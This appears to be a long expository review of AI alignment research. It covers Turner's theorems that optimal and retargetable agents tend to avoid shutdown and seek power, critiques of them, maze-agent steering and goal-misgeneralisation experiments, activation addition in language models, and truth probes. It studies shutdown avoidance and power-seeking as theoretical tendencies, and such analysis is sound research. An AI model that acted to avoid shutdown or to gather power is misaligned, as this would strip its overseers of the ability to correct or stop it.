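The penalty and POWER have an exact relation when the auxiliary goals come from the same distribution as the goals in POWER and the agent cares about the long run. The average penalty for an action, measured per step and per goal, is then at least as large as the change in POWER the action causes, compared with doing nothing. An agent that keeps its average penalty small therefore can't gain or lose much POWER. This is a strong content link, because each formula sets limits on the other.

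### A worked example

Suppose that an agent in a start state can wait there, enter shutdown, or enter a hub. The hub leads to two other end states, a library and a workshop. The agent can't leave an end state. Only end states give reward, and the reward for each is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes long-run reward, so only the end state it reaches matters, even if getting there takes a few more steps.

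A reward function can assign a high number to any state, including one in which the agent is switched off. Each of the three end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal for one third of reward functions and avoiding it is optimal for the other two thirds.

The POWER of a state is the average of the best reward the agent can still reach from it. The highest of *n* independent uniform numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). POWER is therefore 3/4 at the start, where the agent can reach all three end states, 2/3 at the hub, where it can reach two, and 1/2 in shutdown, where it can reach only one.

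To compute the AUP penalty, we compare each action with waiting at the start, which keeps all three end states within reach. Entering the hub rules out shutdown. This makes no difference for the two thirds of goals that rank another end state first, and the average loss over all goals is 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. Entering shutdown rules out the library and the workshop, for an average loss of 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. These average penalties equal the losses of POWER because neither action improves the agent's prospects for any goal.

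The change in POWER and the AUP penalty differ if the agent will be shut down unless it acts. Entering the hub then helps some goals and harms others. Averaged over all goals, the gains come to 1/4 and the losses to 1/12. POWER rises by the difference, 1/6, but the AUP penalty is the sum, 1/3. AUP therefore penalizes the agent more for escaping shutdown than its gain in POWER would suggest.

In the original version, an agent that maximised POWER would wait at the start forever and never collect a reward. An optimal agent gives up some of its options to get the outcome it wants. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses a similar example to show that optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. One action leads to POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the other leads to POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for the rest. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding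 Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the example. A theorem that connects optimal behaviour with POWER therefore needs conditions on the environment.

### What "most reward functions" means

The theorem published in 2021 does not need the worked example's assumption that rewards are uniform and independent, because it counts rearrangements of rewards instead. For example, a reward function might give 10 to shutdown, 5 to the library and 0 to the workshop. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, and the hub leads to the 10 in the other four. In the theorem, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

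The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice. If we exchange the rewards of shutdown and the library, the library becomes the best choice, so the agent should enter the hub. This exchange never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours shutdown has its own counterpart that favours the hub. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour the hub as favour shutdown.

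The exchange works because the environment has a symmetry. If we relabel shutdown as the library, what the agent can do by shutting down becomes part of what it can do through the hub. The general theorem extends this idea to environments with loops and chance events by comparing long-run patterns of how often the agent visits each state, rather than end states. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of these patterns, and the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. The action that leads to the larger set then tends to be optimal for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, and it also tends to lead to more POWER.

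An agent that is shut down can only stay off forever. If it could instead settle in several other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also has results for agents with any discount rate, but these require symmetries that fewer environments have.

### Retargetability

Few trained agents are optimal in a complicated environment. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but this doesn't mean a person buying a ticket has the power to win. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* therefore defines a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. Its example has five end states, two of which the agent is very unlikely to discover. If rewards are uniformly distributed, POWER is 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three end states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

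*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) generalised the swapping argument by identifying the feature of optimal agents that it used, which is retargetability. A decision procedure has adjustable settings, such as the rewards it assigns to outcomes. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, *A*, to another, *B*, if the same rearrangement turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If there are *n* such rearrangements and they never produce the same setting twice, then among the rearrangements of any setting, those that favour *B* outnumber those that favour *A* by at least *n* to 1.

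They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Death can trade places with either fruit, so *n* is 2. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. An agent that picks the best outcome avoids the ghost in four of the six. So does an agent that picks the worst outcome, because the ghost has the lowest utility in only two. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favours the fruit in two arrangements and has no preference between fruit and ghost in the other four.

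The result covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. Agents that settle for a good enough outcome, which some researchers had hoped would be safer, can therefore still tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also applied the idea to training, using the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items can't make it train an agent that leaves. A hypothetical better algorithm could explore three more rooms and find a sword there. If it trains an agent to stay and collect a key because keys are worth more, swapping the values of keys and swords makes it train an agent that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli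 infer from cases like this that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They describe parts of this inference as speculation.

### Where attainable utility drops out

The idea behind AUP enters the 2021 theory through the definition of POWER. The swapping argument then shows that the larger set of options tends to give more POWER and, separately, that it tends to be optimal. The second conclusion doesn't rely on the first, so the proof that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown would still work without the definition of POWER. But the paper would lose its reason for calling this behaviour "power-seeking".

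Attainable utility is even less important in the 2022 theorem, which compares two numbers that depend on a decision procedure's settings. Turner and Tadepalli note that these numbers need not be probabilities, let alone values of states. They bring attainable utility back when they interpret the result, saying that a trained agent seeks power when it moves to states with high average optimal value, and that such states generally let it reach more outcomes.

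Neither proof assumes that impact on people consists of changes in what they can achieve, that random goals can stand in for the right one, or that penalising impact makes an AI safe. Even if AUP failed every safety test, shutdown would still have the top reward in two of the six arrangements. The theorems are therefore linked to impact measures in content, through POWER, but do not depend on them.

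The counting helps explain why abilities to pursue different goals should rise and fall together, which Turner couldn't explain in the AUP paper. In the worked example, entering shutdown makes two thirds of goals harder to achieve and none easier. A single random auxiliary goal has a one in three chance of missing the loss, but the chance that five independent ones all miss it is 1 in 243. This fits the finding that five random goals were enough in the AUP grid worlds. The counting explains why random goals detect a large loss of options, but it doesn't show that the options an agent preserves include the ones people care about.

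### Environments without the right symmetries

The swapping argument requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of another. An online critic gave Turner the example of a car on a one-way street, which can stop anywhere but never reverse. Staying put preserves more options, but for most reward functions the best stopping place is somewhere ahead, so driving on is optimal. Turner answered that this street has no fork. Driving on doesn't lead to a separate set of stopping places, because the car could also reach them after waiting. The theorem still implies that most optimal drivers stop before the last stopping place, which represents shutdown in this example.

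The same critic pointed out that randomness can destroy the symmetry. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts moves at random and the final state includes the ghosts' positions. A player who dies reaches one particular final state with certainty, but a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular one, because the ghost might be anywhere. No relabelling turns the first situation into part of the second, so the 2021 theorem doesn't apply to this version of the game, although staying alive seems just as useful as before.

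*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that irregular randomness can make its conditions hard to meet, and leaves approximate symmetries to future work. Turner replied informally that a little noise in their world would hardly stop agents from trying to survive. That seems right about Pac-Man. But if we rely on common sense to extend the conclusion to cases where the theorem doesn't apply, then any prediction about the real world, where exact symmetries are rare, also depends heavily on common sense.

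### From a count of goals to one agent

A further objection applies even when the symmetries hold. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in one room at 2 and two states in another room at 1. It will shut itself down. It might prefer one of the rooms if its values were rearranged, but it acts on the values it has. The rearrangements help us predict what the agent will do only if a slightly different design or training could have given it one of them.

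The counting gives no reason to believe this, because it gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. Real reward functions usually depend on a few features of the situation, such as points scored or dots eaten. Most rearrangements of such a function would assign rewards to states by no discernible rule, so nobody would write them.

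Turner addressed this problem in a follow-up essay, showing that the tendency survives if the rearranged goals are themselves plausible. This condition can fail. Suppose an agent's reward in a strategy game is a weighted sum of the resources it holds, and all the weights are negative. Shuffling the weights leaves them all negative, so the agent throws its resources away under every rearrangement.

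Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on our description of the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. In our worked example, if Dreamland had eight states, entering it would be optimal for 80% of reward functions and would give the agent POWER of 8/9. By the theorem's reasoning, we could make agents accept something very like shutdown by adding enough harmless states.

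A defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between all those states. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but thinks it gives up the original argument. If we can merge the states in Dreamland because the agent doesn't care how they differ, we also have to ask which differences it cares about outside Dreamland.

Turner's work on features suggests that we could save the counting argument by counting only the features an agent cares about. If the eight dream states share one feature, the figure in the worked example returns to two thirds. But Turner also noted that a different choice of features can reduce a 1,000-to-1 tendency to an even split. To predict a particular agent's behaviour, we therefore have to know something about its goals first, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

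Victoria Krakovna, who had earlier worked on relative reachability, and János Kramár tried to get part of this knowledge from training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), they consider an agent that has learned a goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a new choice about shutdown. Many goals fit those rewards but differ in situations that training didn't cover. If one of these goals favours shutdown, we can swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, which gives a goal that favours staying on. The swap changes none of the rewards the agent received in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well.

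Krakovna and Kramár also assume that an agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. In the worked example, where all rewards are positive, this assumption alone would raise the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from two thirds to all.

This is the best reply to Thorstad's question about nearby agents, because it compares goals that the same training could have produced. It still assumes that the agent has a goal of the right kind and that training doesn't favour some of the compatible goals. For instance, a developer might train an agent to accept shutdown in many situations and find that this behaviour generalises well to new ones.

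Even if we could reliably predict that agents avoid shutdown, we would still lack most of what the argument about human disempowerment needs. Our worked example contains no people. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledges that there is no formal account of when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else. Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument, because it explains why people can't easily stop an AI that is already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try.

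### Power without average value

Some of these problems come from the particular mathematics Turner chose. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the earlier theorems assume agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards over time. He allows any preferences over final outcomes, provided the agent maximises expected utility. He also defines power by the set of lotteries (lists of outcomes with their probabilities) an agent can bring about, without averaging over goals.

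In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other does and some more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. It is almost certain to do so if the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, as they might if the agent gained money or computing power that helped with any goal. Surviving usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because it can do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

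Gallow, another philosopher, had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney agrees that his first results are elementary, but points out that they have consequences for risk. If a position extends an agent's options in every direction, the agent will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it.

Few real choices have this structure, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. In the worked example, the hub offers the library and the workshop but not shutdown, so neither position includes all the options of the other. Tarsney compares them by allowing outcomes to be relabelled, much as Turner did. But he finds that if one position offers more power in this looser sense, an agent is not guaranteed to be more likely to choose it.

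His counterexample has three outcomes. One action gives them probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). After relabelling, the second action offers everything the first does and more. But the third outcome always has the same probability, so the agent takes the first action if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second action if it prefers the second outcome. An agent with random goals is therefore equally likely to take either action.

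Tarsney then proves that no definition of power that agents reliably pursue can rank every pair of options. He concludes that the claim that agents seek power by default has some truth, but may not help much with predictions unless we know something about an agent's goals. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could get its favourite, whatever that was.

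Tarsney recovers a version of the thesis without POWER, although he names Turner and colleagues' work as the closest precedent for his own, so the ideas are connected. His result matters for impact measures because it shows that average attainable value, the concept AUP shares with the theorems, is one of several ways to make the thesis precise.

### Turner's objection to the 2021 paper

Turner's own main objection, which doesn't concern symmetries, is that the power-seeking papers treat reward as the agent's goal, so readers might take optimal policies as a guide to what reinforcement learning produces. This worry led Turner to fantasize about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

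The objection comes from the thinking behind shard theory, since it applies the argument of "Reward is not the optimization target" to the theorems. In the worked example, an agent rewarded for reaching the library might learn only to turn towards the hub, whatever lies beyond it, and a count of optimal policies would not describe that agent.

The objection concerns the step from a reward function to the behaviour of an agent trained on it, and someone who rejects shard theory's account of that step could keep the older interpretation. The objection doesn't show any error in the proofs or affect whether AUP works.

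The objection weakens the 2022 theorem less. Turner and Tadepalli mention the objection in a footnote, and their theorem can treat the whole training process as the decision procedure, with the reward function as its parameter. The theorem then applies only if changing the reward function changes the trained agents' behavior in the right way. The agents don't have to want the reward, and they could act from many shards. Turner thought the second paper might therefore apply to realistic agents, while the first could not.

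Researchers could test whether a given training process is retargetable in this sense. Turner suggested training simulated agents on many different rewards and checking how far their behaviour follows the reward. An agent rewarded for moving right should learn to move left when the designers reverse the reward. But a system that learns by imitating people has no reward function to rearrange, and it is biased towards the behaviour in its examples. Language models begin by imitating text and often go through reinforcement learning afterwards. How far the theorem applies to them depends on how much that later training can change their behaviour.

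## What steering experiments show about shard theory

In the maze experiments, Turner's team tried to redirect an agent by editing a trained network's activations while it ran, instead of changing the reward. Shard theory gave them a reason to think such edits could switch goals on and off, so steering is most closely tied to the theory in these experiments. Steering a language model draws much less on the theory.

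### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The team used a maze network that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In one of the study's games, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was moved, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

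For the maze version, they trained 15 networks to guide a mouse from the bottom-left corner to a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. Turner's team mostly studied the fifth network. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10, and by the end of training the mouse reached it in almost every maze.

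When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and sometimes did neither. The most informative mazes have a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, collected about 5,000 of these, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if

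- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the walk from the fork to the cheese was long, or
- the cheese was far from the fork in a straight line.

The third effect would be odd in an agent that only wants to reach the cheese quickly, because the mouse can't walk through walls and such an agent should count steps. The first effect is also odd. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it follows.

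### What people predicted

Members of the team wrote down predictions as they worked. Before publishing any results, Turner also posted a questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), so that outsiders could record their predictions too. Turner promised to publish the team's answers later. The first report of the results, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and Grietzer, 2023), mentions only some of those answers.

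The clearest success concerns the third distance, the straight-line distance to the cheese. Before the project began, Turner had proposed one behavioural experiment to test whether this distance matters after accounting for the number of steps. Shard theory suggests that it might, because if training strengthened cheese-seeking when the cheese was close by, then cheese that looks close should trigger it even if the path is long.

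However, straight-line distance from the fork has the weakest effect of the three distances. In a second batch of mazes, some versions of the analysis predicted just as well without it. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 of the 15 networks. In all 13, cheese-seeking was less likely when either of the other two distances was longer, but straight-line distance from the fork had no effect in three networks and the opposite effect in one.

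People could also predict the effect without shard theory. One outsider expected straight-line distance to matter because a convolutional network could easily learn a rule like "go to the cheese when it is near" and apply it everywhere in the image. (This forecaster had already talked with the team about its results, so the prediction was not entirely blind.)

The questionnaire also asked whether the network would turn out to have a single objective, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder. Of the four people who gave a probability for a single objective, one said 80% and the other three said 10% or less. Two of those three thought "something weirder" was more likely than several goals. So the idea of a single fixed goal, the main rival to shard theory, had few supporters among the people who answered.

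Some of the team's expectations failed. They expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese at a fork far from the corner, because such forks look less like the ones in training. Their first analysis showed the opposite. A reader warned that the distances were too closely correlated for the direction of the effect to mean much, and further analysis supported this warning. The team had also expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. In some mazes the mouse pursued neither, and they at first dismissed these mazes as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the network's goals were more complicated.

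Turner's forecasts about the technique did better. After failing in January to find any useful vector besides the cheese vector, Turner gave a new idea a 30% chance of working on the first attempt, and it did. Turner also gave an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work in at least seven of the other 14 networks. It worked in 13, though one of those was doubtful. The exception was the network trained with the cheese always in the same place, which never took a detour to reach cheese. These forecasts show that Turner had good judgement about activation edits, but they are less informative about shard theory, because anyone impressed by the first cheese vector might have made them.

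### Eleven channels and one edited activation

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The team looked through the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

To test whether the rest of the network used these channels to locate the cheese, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with ones from other mazes. The swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels must carry something besides the cheese's position, because otherwise the second figure would be zero.

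The team then set one activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the route from the start to the top-right corner. Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

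Mini and colleagues measured success by the average probability of a correct move on the way to the target, using a geometric mean so that long and short routes are comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per move, so they don't give the probability of reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong turn about 1% of the time. At 0.695, this would rise to about 3%.

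Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

### Does the edit change a goal or a belief?

The cheese vector is the difference between a layer's activations when there is cheese in the maze and when there isn't. If a layer had only two activations, with values (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). The team computed the vector once, with the mouse at the start, where subtracting it restores the activations for a maze without cheese. But they then subtracted it everywhere in the maze, where the activations are different. Over 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its movements incoherent.

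Subtracting the vector often made the mouse behave just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze. If subtracting the vector removed a desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested instead that the subtraction hides cheese at one location from the network. This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese.

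A reader of the first report raised the same doubt about channel 55, asking why the team called it part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must be made of simpler parts that are not motivations, and that a channel that attracts the mouse to a place can be one such part. The channels also seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The reader accepted that motivation must have simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent that makes complicated plans.

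The cheese vector and the edit to channel 55 can fairly be described as misleading the agent about where the cheese is, which would leave its goal unchanged. Both edits could therefore work on an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese, so their success is weak evidence that the network contains shards.

The top-right vector is more plausibly an edit to a goal. Turner computed it by taking the network's activations for a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner and subtracting those for the same maze without the path. Adding this vector drew the mouse into the corner, often even in mazes with different walls. Subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects, as we would expect if the network had two influences that researchers could edit separately.

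But this vector had no effect in one small maze, and a vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Subtracting the original vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, which Turner could not explain. The vector might also work by making the network respond as if a path to the corner were open, which would again be closer to a change of belief.

### What goal misgeneralisation already explains

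Langosco and colleagues say an agent's goal has misgeneralised when the agent acts competently in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward. This explains why the mouse heads for the corner, but it seems to explain less about why the same mouse goes to the cheese in other mazes.

A commenter on the first report uses this point to defend shard theory. During training, the mouse earned nothing for just reaching the 5 × 5 region in the corner, because it still had to find the cheese there. If training simply selected a goal that maximised reward, it should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Another reader doubted that anyone held such an extreme view of training.

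The second reader has a point. Langosco and colleagues had already found, somewhat to their surprise, that their networks kept using location as a guide until the cheese region became quite large. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation concerns an agent's behaviour and does not require a single goal inside the network. "Head for the corner, but take any cheese that is close" would count as a misgeneralised goal and would also fit much of what shard theorists expect.

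The behavioural results count against the simplest rival model, an agent that gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and prefers to reach them sooner. The team also considered a more flexible model, in which the mouse gets some value at every step from being near the corner and a fixed value from the cheese, but has not learned that reaching the cheese ends the game. Such a mouse would lose less value by taking cheese near the corner. The team doubted that this model would predict the mouse's behaviour well, but had not ruled it out.

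One critic thought the whole pattern came from weak training. He or she offered to bet at even odds that a stronger algorithm, DreamerV3, would produce a mouse that got the cheese in over 90% of new mazes. Turner said such a result would be somewhat surprising. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares sometimes went to the corner, although that region covers the whole of many mazes.

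### Later agents

Shard theory predicts that context activates the influences on a network's behaviour. To look for this in the same network, a researcher removed all the walls from the maze. Without cheese, the mouse preferred the top-right corner when it was near an edge but showed no clear preference in the middle. Cheese changed the mouse's behaviour when it was nearby but had little effect when it was far away. Yet linear probes at almost every layer could detect whether cheese was present, wherever the mouse was, so the network contained information about distant cheese that mostly did not affect its behaviour.

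This fits the idea of a cheese shard that becomes active at close range. It also fits the explanation that a convolutional network, with its small filters, learns a local rule because local rules are easy for it to learn. The experiment covered one network in mazes unlike any from its training, so it can't show which explanation is better.

Other researchers studied how an agent chooses among several targets by training a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. Even in a maze with no locks, where the agent could go straight to any of them, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

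The same channels in the network were active for every target, but at different levels, and these levels rose as the agent collected each item. Adding a constant may therefore have made an early stage of the game resemble a later one. Subtracting the activations for a particular target, as with the cheese vector, gave much less control.

The Heist agent pursued different targets in different contexts, as shard theory would predict. But the theory's supporters had also claimed that goals are made of small circuits that researchers can edit separately. The agent's network fits that claim less well, because its targets looked more like settings of one shared mechanism.

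*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the largest follow-up and examines how training produces these preferences. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 possible pairs.

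The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores determining how likely the agent was to prefer one object to the other. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences between objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

Their preferences also depended on their history. After the second stage, agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. If the objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

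This supports the shard theorists' claim that an agent's values depend on the path its training took. But Brown and Young took their explanation from psychological models of associative learning, and they also connect their results to known effects in which a dominant feature can keep a neural network from learning others. Consistent scores also fit an agent with one stable ranking of objects about as well as they fit one with several influences that add up.

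It is still hard to predict which features an agent will come to value. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, but in an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Shard theory and its rivals all allow for either result.

### Activation addition in language models

Activation addition is the method that Turner's team took from mazes to language models. To make GPT-2's text more loving, we subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", as before, and add the scaled difference at the same layer when the model reads a new prompt. If one of the first two prompts has fewer tokens, we pad it to match the other.

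Suppose the layer has only three activations, with values (4, 1, 2) for "Love" and (0, 1, 3) for "Hate". The difference is (4, 0, −1), and multiplying it by a strength of 0.5 gives (2, 0, −0.5). If the new prompt's activations are (1, 5, 2), adding this vector gives (3, 5, 1.5), which the later layers receive. The change in the first activation might carry the emotional tone. But we have also changed the third, and that difference might come from something irrelevant, such as how common the two words are.

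For this to work, the model's activations on loving text must differ from those on hateful text in roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. This is the linear representation hypothesis applied to one concept. The later layers must also respond to changes in that direction, because a probe may detect a direction that has no effect on what the model writes. The push must also be small enough that the later layers can still process the activations normally.

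Steering a model this way requires no claim about where values come from. White's smile vector used the same subtraction in a program that generates faces, and the method doesn't require that program to have values. A language model has learned to continue text by many authors, some loving and some hateful, so everyone should expect it to be able to produce both kinds of text. Moving it from one to the other does not show that reward has strengthened competing influences inside it, and GPT-2 had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

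### When steering works

If steering relies on consistent directions, we can use geometry to predict when it should fail. Researchers often average the differences from many pairs of prompts, hoping that irrelevant features cancel out. Suppose we scale each of *n* differences to length 1 and the average cosine similarity between them is *r*. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The length of their average is then

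√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

With 100 pairs, the length is about 0.90 if *r* is 0.8, but only 0.33 if *r* is 0.1. This length is also how far a typical pair moves along the shared direction. When *r* is 0.1, the steering vector describes most of the examples badly, and making it stronger would not fix that.

Braun and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually worked on average but often pushed individual answers the wrong way. It worked better when the differences between the training examples pointed in similar directions. In a 2026 thesis, Braun reached the same conclusion and added that different prompt styles can produce quite different vectors that work about equally well. This makes it harder to think of a steering vector as the single correct direction for a behaviour.

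Bhattarai and Alhanai likewise found that steering works better when wanted and unwanted answers are well separated, but some evidence conflicts with this. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures, and found that measures of separation did not predict which ones would be easy to steer. Success depended heavily on the type of behaviour, and stronger steering increased the behaviour only up to a point, then weakened it. The two studies used different behaviours and measures, so separation may predict success better within some families of behaviour than across all of them.

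*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and finetuning as ways to make two of Google's open Gemma models write about a chosen concept while still following instructions fluently. Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning, and steering vectors made by subtracting average activations did much worse. These vectors did very well at detecting whether a concept was present, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at controlling it.

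Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained steering vectors for an early version of Gemini 1.5. The vectors raised the model's score by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On the next version, well-chosen prompts did at least as well as the vectors, and the team ended the project.

Few of these results, if any, would clearly have been different if shard theory were false. If directions for a behaviour are inconsistent, steering will be unreliable whether or not the model has shards. A model could also have many shards encoded nonlinearly, and steering would then fail even though the theory was true. Prompting might beat steering simply because developers train models to follow prompts but not to handle added vectors.

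A more informative experiment would separate what a model pursues from what it believes. Researchers could train an agent to pursue two goals in different contexts, then look for a vector that switches the goal without changing the agent's answers about its surroundings. The vector should work in new places and with new obstacles. Such a vector would be less surprising if shard theory were true, but a single mechanism with adjustable targets, like the one in the Heist network, might also allow it.

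### Content and dependence

In the maze work, computing the cheese vector requires two pictures of a maze and a subtraction, but no shard theory. The theory appears in the questions the team asked, such as whether separate influences compete at a fork, and in Turner's description of channel 55 as part of a motivation. Someone who rejected the theory could repeat every edit but would describe the results differently.

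The edits do not depend on shard theory. They require only activations that represent the cheese or the path to the corner, and later layers that use those activations. An agent with one goal could have both. Only the stronger claim, that the team edited the mouse's goals separately, requires something like shards, and the top-right vector supports that claim better than the cheese vector.

Activation addition in language models does not use shard theory's claims or depend on their being true. It depends on finding an activation direction that has a fairly consistent effect across contexts. If no such direction can be found for some behaviour, an engineer has to find another way to control it, whether or not shard theory is right about how values form.

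## What truth-probe experiments show about eliciting latent knowledge

Unlike a steering vector, a truth probe doesn't have to change what a model does. But ELK requires more than separating true statements from false ones on familiar questions. A probe that tracked what most people believe would be right about subjects like capital cities, but would go wrong on the questions where people need help. High accuracy on familiar questions therefore doesn't show whether a probe is tracking truth or common belief.

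### How contrast-consistent search works

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) train a probe on yes-no questions without using the correct answers. They write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one half of this contrast pair is true. They run the model on both halves and record the activations at the last token.

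The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting each set's average from the activations in that set. If an activation averages 5 on the "Yes" texts and 1 on the "No" texts, it averages 0 on both afterwards. They hope that the main difference left within each pair is that one text is true.

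The probe takes a weighted sum of these normalised activations and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is true. Let *p*⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

Consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

Confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

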